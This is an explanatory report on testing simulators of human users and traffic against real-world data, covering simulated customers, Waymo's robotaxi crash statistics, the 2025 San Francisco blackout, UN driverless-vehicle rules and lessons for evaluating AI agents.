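The evidence supports a procedure that keeps most of the speed of simulation. Suppose a company's assistant asks customers for all their booking details at once, and the company wants to know whether a new version that asks one question at a time would complete more bookings. The company can adjust its simulated customers to match recorded conversations with the old version. A good fit to those records does not test the simulation, because the adjustment produced the fit.

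To test the simulator, the company should run the simulated customers on the new version before any person uses it, and seal a forecast of how many bookings customers will complete, how much this will vary between easy and hard tasks and between groups of customers, and how many people will give up after each question. The forecast should also include the change from the old version, because the decision depends on it. An obvious baseline is to predict no change. If the simulator's forecast is no more accurate than that, the simulator has no value for this decision, however lifelike its messages are.

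The company then randomly assigns real customers to the two versions. It should leave out anyone whose conversations it used to adjust the simulator. The sample can be fairly small if results with simulated and real customers differ widely. If an assistant succeeds 78% of the time with simulated customers and 64% with people, about 75 human conversations will reveal the difference four times out of five. Each dialect or level of difficulty that the company checks separately needs a similar number. Zhou and colleagues suggest giving people a smaller set of tasks that still covers every area and includes easy and hard cases.

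The result should be judged against how well one group of people predicts another, not against perfect agreement. Zhou and colleagues found that the agent's success rates at a given level of difficulty differed by about 8 points on average between groups of people. GPT-4o, the best simulator on this measure, differed from people by 9.6 points, so little of that difference could be attributed to the simulation. However, it was one of the worst at matching how people write.

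The human sample can also correct the simulator's forecast. Suppose that the assistant succeeds in 75% of 1,000 tasks with simulated customers. On 100 of those tasks, it succeeds 74% of the time with simulated customers and 62% with people. Subtracting the 12-point difference gives a corrected estimate of 63% for all 1,000 tasks. Whether this is more precise than using the 62% alone depends on the correlation ρ between the two sets of results, task by task. If both vary equally, with variance σ², the variance of the corrected estimate from n shared tasks is about

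2σ²(1 − ρ)/n

compared with σ²/n for the human results alone. The correction therefore helps only if ρ is above 0.5. For naming medical conditions, where Bean and colleagues found no relationship between scenarios, it would have roughly doubled the variance, and the simulated patients would have been worse than useless for this purpose.

A simulator that fails these checks can still reveal faults. In Bean and colleagues' study, a chatbot told a user in Britain to call the Australian emergency number. A developer who saw that answer given to a simulated patient would have to fix it, even if the patient was unrealistic, but would not know how often real patients would get it.

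## Validating automated cars among human drivers

Road traffic allows a much larger check on forecasts about mixed groups of people and AI systems than any company could run with recruited customers. Automated cars share the streets with people going about their day, and US regulators require the companies to report crashes. By Waymo's count, its robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

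### Replayed traffic and traffic that reacts

Developers test new driving software in simulation before it goes on the road, and the simplest simulation replays recorded traffic. A car with sensors records the movements of everyone around it. The developer then puts the new software in that car's place, while everyone else moves as they did in the recording. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes a widely used test called nuPlan, points out that this kind of simulation quickly diverges from reality once the software does something the recording car did not.

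Suppose the new software moves the tested car into a lane 12 metres ahead of a replayed car, which drove at a steady 15 metres per second in the recording. The tested car is travelling at 12 metres per second, so the gap shrinks by 3 metres every second. After 4 seconds the replayed car hits the tested car from behind, and the developer records a crash. A real driver might take a second to react and then brake gently, slowing by 1 metre per second each second. The gap would shrink by 3 metres before the driver braked and by another 4.5 metres before the speeds matched. The cars would still be 4.5 metres apart, so the lane change would be inconsiderate but wouldn't cause a crash.

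Replay can also hide a crash. Suppose the driver behind braked in the recording because the recording car had signalled. In the replay, that driver's car brakes again even if the new software cuts in without signalling. The software passes the test, although a real driver might have had no warning.

For a closed-loop test, the developer needs a model of how other road users react. A common choice is the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration mainly from its speed and the gap to the car ahead. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert et al., 2023) warns that cars replayed from recordings look too aggressive because they never give way, while cars that follow a formula like this are too accommodating. The formula also controls only speed, so these cars never cut in. In the nuPlan benchmark, pedestrians and cyclists don't react because their behaviour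 is hard to model.

The choice of model for the surrounding traffic can change an automated driver's test result. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the formula that controlled the other simulated cars with a model trained on recorded traffic, then scored the same automated drivers again out of 100.

| Driver under test | Score in formula traffic | Score in learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Person (recorded route) | 75.9 | 94.3 |
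| Rule-based software | 72.4 | 70.8 |
| GC-PGP, a learned program | 56.5 | 59.8 |

When the surrounding cars followed a formula, a real person's driving scored only slightly better than simple software. At one junction, a formula car coming from the right always forced its way through, whereas the learned car gave way as a person would. Some of the change in scores after switching to learned cars may come from the scoring itself. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) points out that parts of such scores penalise any departure from the recording. It also describes a study by Hagedorn and colleagues, who made a similar switch for many driving programs. Tests with formula cars had overestimated how well the programs drove, and the switch changed their ranking.

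A driver in a recording may brake for an obstacle that the recording car could not see. In *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) explain that a traffic model trained on such recordings learns to stop for no visible reason. Comparing the model with the recordings does not reveal the error, because the recordings contain the same unexplained stops. The error appears only when the simulated cars drive on their own. Wang and colleagues added a second model that rates possible moves using the whole scene, and this reduced collisions between simulated road users by 31%.

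### Scoring the realism of simulated road users

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which began in 2023, compares models of road users on the same recordings. Entrants receive a map and about one second of a recorded scene, and must simulate 32 possible 8-second continuations. Each simulation includes up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians, whose movements are updated ten times a second. The model of the automated car must be separate from the model of everyone else, so that a developer could swap in new driving software.

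The score depends on how probable the real continuation was, as estimated from the simulated ones. The original version used nine measures: four of motion (such as speed and turning), three of interaction (such as collisions and distance to the nearest object), and two of position on the road. Waymo's *Sim Agents* describes the 2025 version, which also checks whether cars run red lights.

The 32 continuations of 80 steps give 2,560 simulated speeds per car, which the scorer sorts into bins. If 640 of them fall into the same bin as the car's real speed at some moment, that moment scores 0.25. The scorer then averages over moments, road users and scenes, and combines speed with the other measures using fixed weights. Even 32 exact copies of the real continuation would not score 1, because a car's speed changes over the 8 seconds and so falls into several bins.

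*Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists recent results under the 2025 scoring.

| Simulated road users | Realism score |
|---|---|
| Keep their last speed and direction | 0.3985 |
| VBD | 0.7200 |
| TrajTok | 0.7852 |
| SMART-R1 | 0.7855 |
| Exact copies of the real continuation | 0.8330 |

SMART-R1's score is 89% of the way from the crudest model's score to that of the copies. Waymo announced no formal contest for 2026 on its *Challenges* page, but researchers can still submit models to the leaderboard.

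A high realism score does not guarantee that simulated drivers will react well to new software. Exact replays of recorded driving have the best possible score but cannot react at all. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) made the automated car depart from its recorded route and counted how often other cars ran into it or came dangerously close. Learned models did much better than replay. But a model called MTR had fewer collisions than one called CTG, although CTG scored as more realistic on two standard measures. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the model with the highest realism score also had a higher collision rate than its competitors.

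Cornelisse's *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* gives a reason for such mismatches. Half of the score depends on collisions and leaving the road, but in a sample of 5,000 scenes, 4.2% of the recorded paths included a collision and 16.3% left the road, mostly because of errors in the data. Cornelisse then scored an imaginary driver who did exactly what the recorded people did, except that it never hit anything or left the road. It scored 0.72, which would have put it 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard.

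Some entrants in 2023 discarded simulated futures that contained crashes. Montali and colleagues caution that this may also discard crashes the automated car caused, making it look safer than it is. Entrants also supplied the software that drove the automated car. Montali and colleagues suggest testing the entrants' simulated road users with driving software the entrants have never seen, similar to testing with held-out partners in Overcooked.

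### The number of miles needed to show a low death rate

Real driving avoids the faults of simulation, but fatal crashes are so rare that it takes a very long time to learn anything about them. Let F be the probability of a death in one mile. If it is the same for every mile, the probability of driving n miles without a death is

(1 − F)ⁿ ≈ e^(−Fn)

To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below F, a developer needs a run of miles so long that a car with rate F would have had only a 1 − C chance of completing it without a death. Setting e^(−Fn) equal to 1 − C gives

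n = −ln(1 − C)/F

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far automated cars would have to drive without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. At the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance is about 275 million miles (−ln(0.05) / 0.0000000109). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it.

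That is the best case, in which no one dies. After a single death, the distance needed for the same claim rises to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, rather than just show that it is below the human average, a developer would have to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

Waymo has now driven almost 275 million miles, but it acknowledges that this is still too few to compare fatalities with those of human drivers in the places where it operates. It also counts crashes regardless of who is at fault. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man died in Dallas in August 2026 after a car hit him and caused him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. Leaving out such crashes would require a judgement about each one, and the developer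 has an interest in the result.

### Why old miles may not count for new conditions

The formula assumes that F never changes, but new software breaks this assumption. If a company drives 275 million miles without a death but spreads them evenly over ten versions, each version has 27.5 million miles, which rules out only a death rate more than ten times the human average. Waymo pools the data from all its versions, explaining that splitting them would make the comparison less precise. The pooled data can show whether its service has been safe so far. Counting the old miles as evidence for next month's version requires assuming that the update introduced no serious fault, which the crash record cannot test in advance.

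Crash rates also vary by city. Waymo's injury crash rate ranged from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human benchmark varied more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so the percentage improvement in one city poorly predicts the improvement in the next. None of these cities gets much snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways.

The people nearby may also change their behaviour. RAND's *To Hit the Road, Driverless Cars Must Be Safe, Not Perfect* (2015) asks whether pedestrians will step in front of automated cars once they trust the cars to stop. Drivers might cut in more often for the same reason. This could increase crashes even if the software stayed the same, and it would be easy to miss in the early miles, when few people had met an automated car. In the road game described earlier, people also changed their choices when the share of AI agents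 rose. A crash rate measured with a few robotaxis in a city may therefore not hold when they make up a third of the traffic.

### What the crash records show

For less severe outcomes, the miles are plentiful. Waymo's figures run to June 2026 and cover Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
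| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row represents about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. Most of the uncertainty comes from the benchmark. People don't report many crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate, assuming that 32% go unreported. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be 74%, instead of 82%. Waymo also gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

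Even the choice of unit can distort a comparison of crash rates. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then collide with each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. An automated car that hits somebody after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of them, but it would look twice as dangerous to an analyst who compared its record with human crashes per mile instead of crashed vehicles per mile.

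An independent study of older data reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) examined reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. According to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The researchers had to judge which crashes to count, but the difference would disappear only if they had wrongly excluded about 135. For injury crashes alone, the rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

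The two sources appear to differ much more in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes and IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. They measured different outcomes over different periods and against different benchmarks, so both figures can be right. A city choosing between them would first have to decide whether it cares about injury crashes or all police-reportable crashes. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% above the human rate, but the sample was small.

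TechSpot lists further objections to the IIHS comparison. The human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so beating it does not prove that a robotaxi drives better than an attentive person. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and crashes at lower speeds usually cause milder injuries. IIHS also complains that companies have to report crashes but not miles driven. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody outside the other companies can calculate their crash rates.

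The reduction also differs greatly between types of crash. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) began to analyse this difference at 56.7 million miles. In the latest data, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 expected from the human benchmark, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, against 169 expected. Front-to-rear crashes therefore made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with only about a sixth of the human total. The counts do not show which vehicle ran into which, but a front-to-rear crash depends on how the driver behind responds as well as on the car in front. A forecast that scaled down every type of human crash by 82% would have got the total right, but it would have predicted far too many intersection crashes and too few front-to-rear ones.

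### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across a third of San Francisco, according to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025). Many Waymo cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic. Some blocked one another, as Stanford CIS observed from pictures of the scene.

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights on the day of the San Francisco power cut. But a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Waymo's explanation that these requests spiked and the replies came late. The power cut also affected mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in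 emergencies* (2025).

Testing one car would not have revealed the problem, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose ten remote workers each need a minute per request, so they can answer 600 an hour. If each car asks once in ten hours on a normal day, the workers can support 6,000 cars. If every car asks six times an hour during a power cut, they can support only 100. With 200 cars, 600 more unanswered requests pile up every hour. These numbers are invented, but any system of this kind has a point beyond which requests arrive faster than workers can answer them. That point depends on the number of cars and workers rather than on how well a car drives.

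The stall hardly shows up in the averages. Waymo's crash figures include collisions with a robotaxi that has stopped in the road, but not a blocked street or a delayed fire engine. The stall would also barely change a yearly average of traffic delay, because nine hours is only 0.1% of the year. A city preparing for an earthquake instead needs a forecast of the largest number of cars that could stop at once and how long it would take to move them.

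Fortune (2025) reports that Philip Koopman, an expert on automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, called the stall an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of faulty software in the cars. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo told its fleet to pull over, brought the cars back in waves and later gave them more information about regional power cuts. The added information should reduce the number of requests in the next power cut, but it would not necessarily help if something else, such as smoke or flooding, caused all the cars to send requests at once.

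### Cars that learned different rules

The San Francisco cars all ran the same software. Cars from different developers may fail for the opposite reason, because they follow rules that are each sensible but conflict with one another. Hammond and colleagues tested this with language models in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on a US rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. A separate model described road scenes to both, and each chose what to do.

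The trained pair failed to clear a path for the emergency vehicle in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for two copies without the special training. Each trained model would have passed a driving test in its own country, so the failure came from combining them.

The experiment is a demonstration, and its failure rate is not a reliable estimate for real cars. GPT-3.5 is an old language model that was choosing actions from text, and real driving software adapts to local traffic law. Hammond and colleagues also report no pair in which both models learned the same country's rule, so the extra training itself could have caused some of the failures. The result does suggest that developers could run an inexpensive test of their software together in simulation before their cars share a street. Where two rules conflict, the developers can agree on one in advance, as drivers already do about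 which side of the road to use.

### How regulators combine the evidence

Since no single method covers all these failures, regulators now ask for several. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They also need a safety management system, a set of procedures that regulators can audit for finding and handling risks throughout the vehicle's life. The proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) requires tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, as well as monitoring and reporting after release.

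| Evidence | What it is good at finding | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Errors in rare and dangerous situations | Reactions that the simulated road users lack |
| Track tests | Differences between the real car and the simulated one | Anything the testers did not stage |
| Road tests | Trouble with ordinary human drivers | Rare events |
| Audits | Too few remote workers, or no plan for a power cut | Whether a good plan works on the day |
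| Monitoring after release | Failures that nobody had thought of | Harm done before the first report |

The forum adopted two documents, a Global Technical Regulation and UN Regulation No. 185, according to *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) by the motoring federation FIA. Regulation No. 185 covers vehicles including cars, buses and lorries, and is not yet in force. Countries in the underlying agreement have six months to object (United Nations, 2026). Because the UN Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July, that period cannot end before late January 2027. FIA describes the rules as a beginning, not definitive proof that the technology is safe.

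Monitoring has already caught faults that earlier tests missed. In June 2026, nearly 4,000 Waymo robotaxis were recalled after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Because the cars share software, a fault found in a few of them is a reason to correct them all, but all of them are exposed until someone finds it.

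Staged release limits that exposure. A company starts with a few cars in a small area and adds more only if the record stays good. By the mileage formula, if a fault causes a crash once in a million miles, the company has to drive about 3 million miles for a 95% chance of seeing such a crash. For a fault ten times rarer, it has to drive 30 million, so early stages mainly catch common faults. They also cannot reveal failures that depend on fleet size. In the invented example above, 50 cars would have come through the power cut without a backlog. Before each expansion, a company would therefore have to simulate the larger fleet and its remote workers, or deliberately make the cars ask for help and see how many requests the workers can handle.

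### What carries over to general-purpose AI agents

The formula works for any failure that is rare and easy to recognise. To show with 95% confidence that an office agent sends a confidential file to the wrong person in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks, a company needs about 300,000 tasks without such a mistake. As with cars, the tasks have to resemble future ones and come from the same version of the agent. A mile of city driving is a reasonable unit because most miles carry similar risks. Tasks vary much more, so a company would learn almost nothing about how the agent handles payments from 300,000 calendar bookings.

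Replayed conversations have the same weakness as replayed traffic. The lesson of the power cut may be even more useful, because many companies plan to have people approve an agent's risky actions. Human approval works if requests arrive a few at a time. If a payment system fails and a thousand agents ask for approval within a minute, the agents can all get stuck waiting, or the people may start approving requests without reading them. A company can rehearse such a surge and decide in advance what an agent should do while it waits.

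Crash records are the hardest part of this approach to reproduce for AI agents. Police, insurers and airbag systems record serious crashes whether or not the developer wants them recorded, and billions of miles of human driving provide a benchmark. Nobody keeps a comparable count of how often office workers send a file to the wrong person or misread a contract. Many of an agent's mistakes also leave no visible damage, so a company could monitor complaints for a year and still not know the agent's error rate. To measure it, the company would have to check a random sample of finished tasks by hand and have people do some of the same tasks for comparison.
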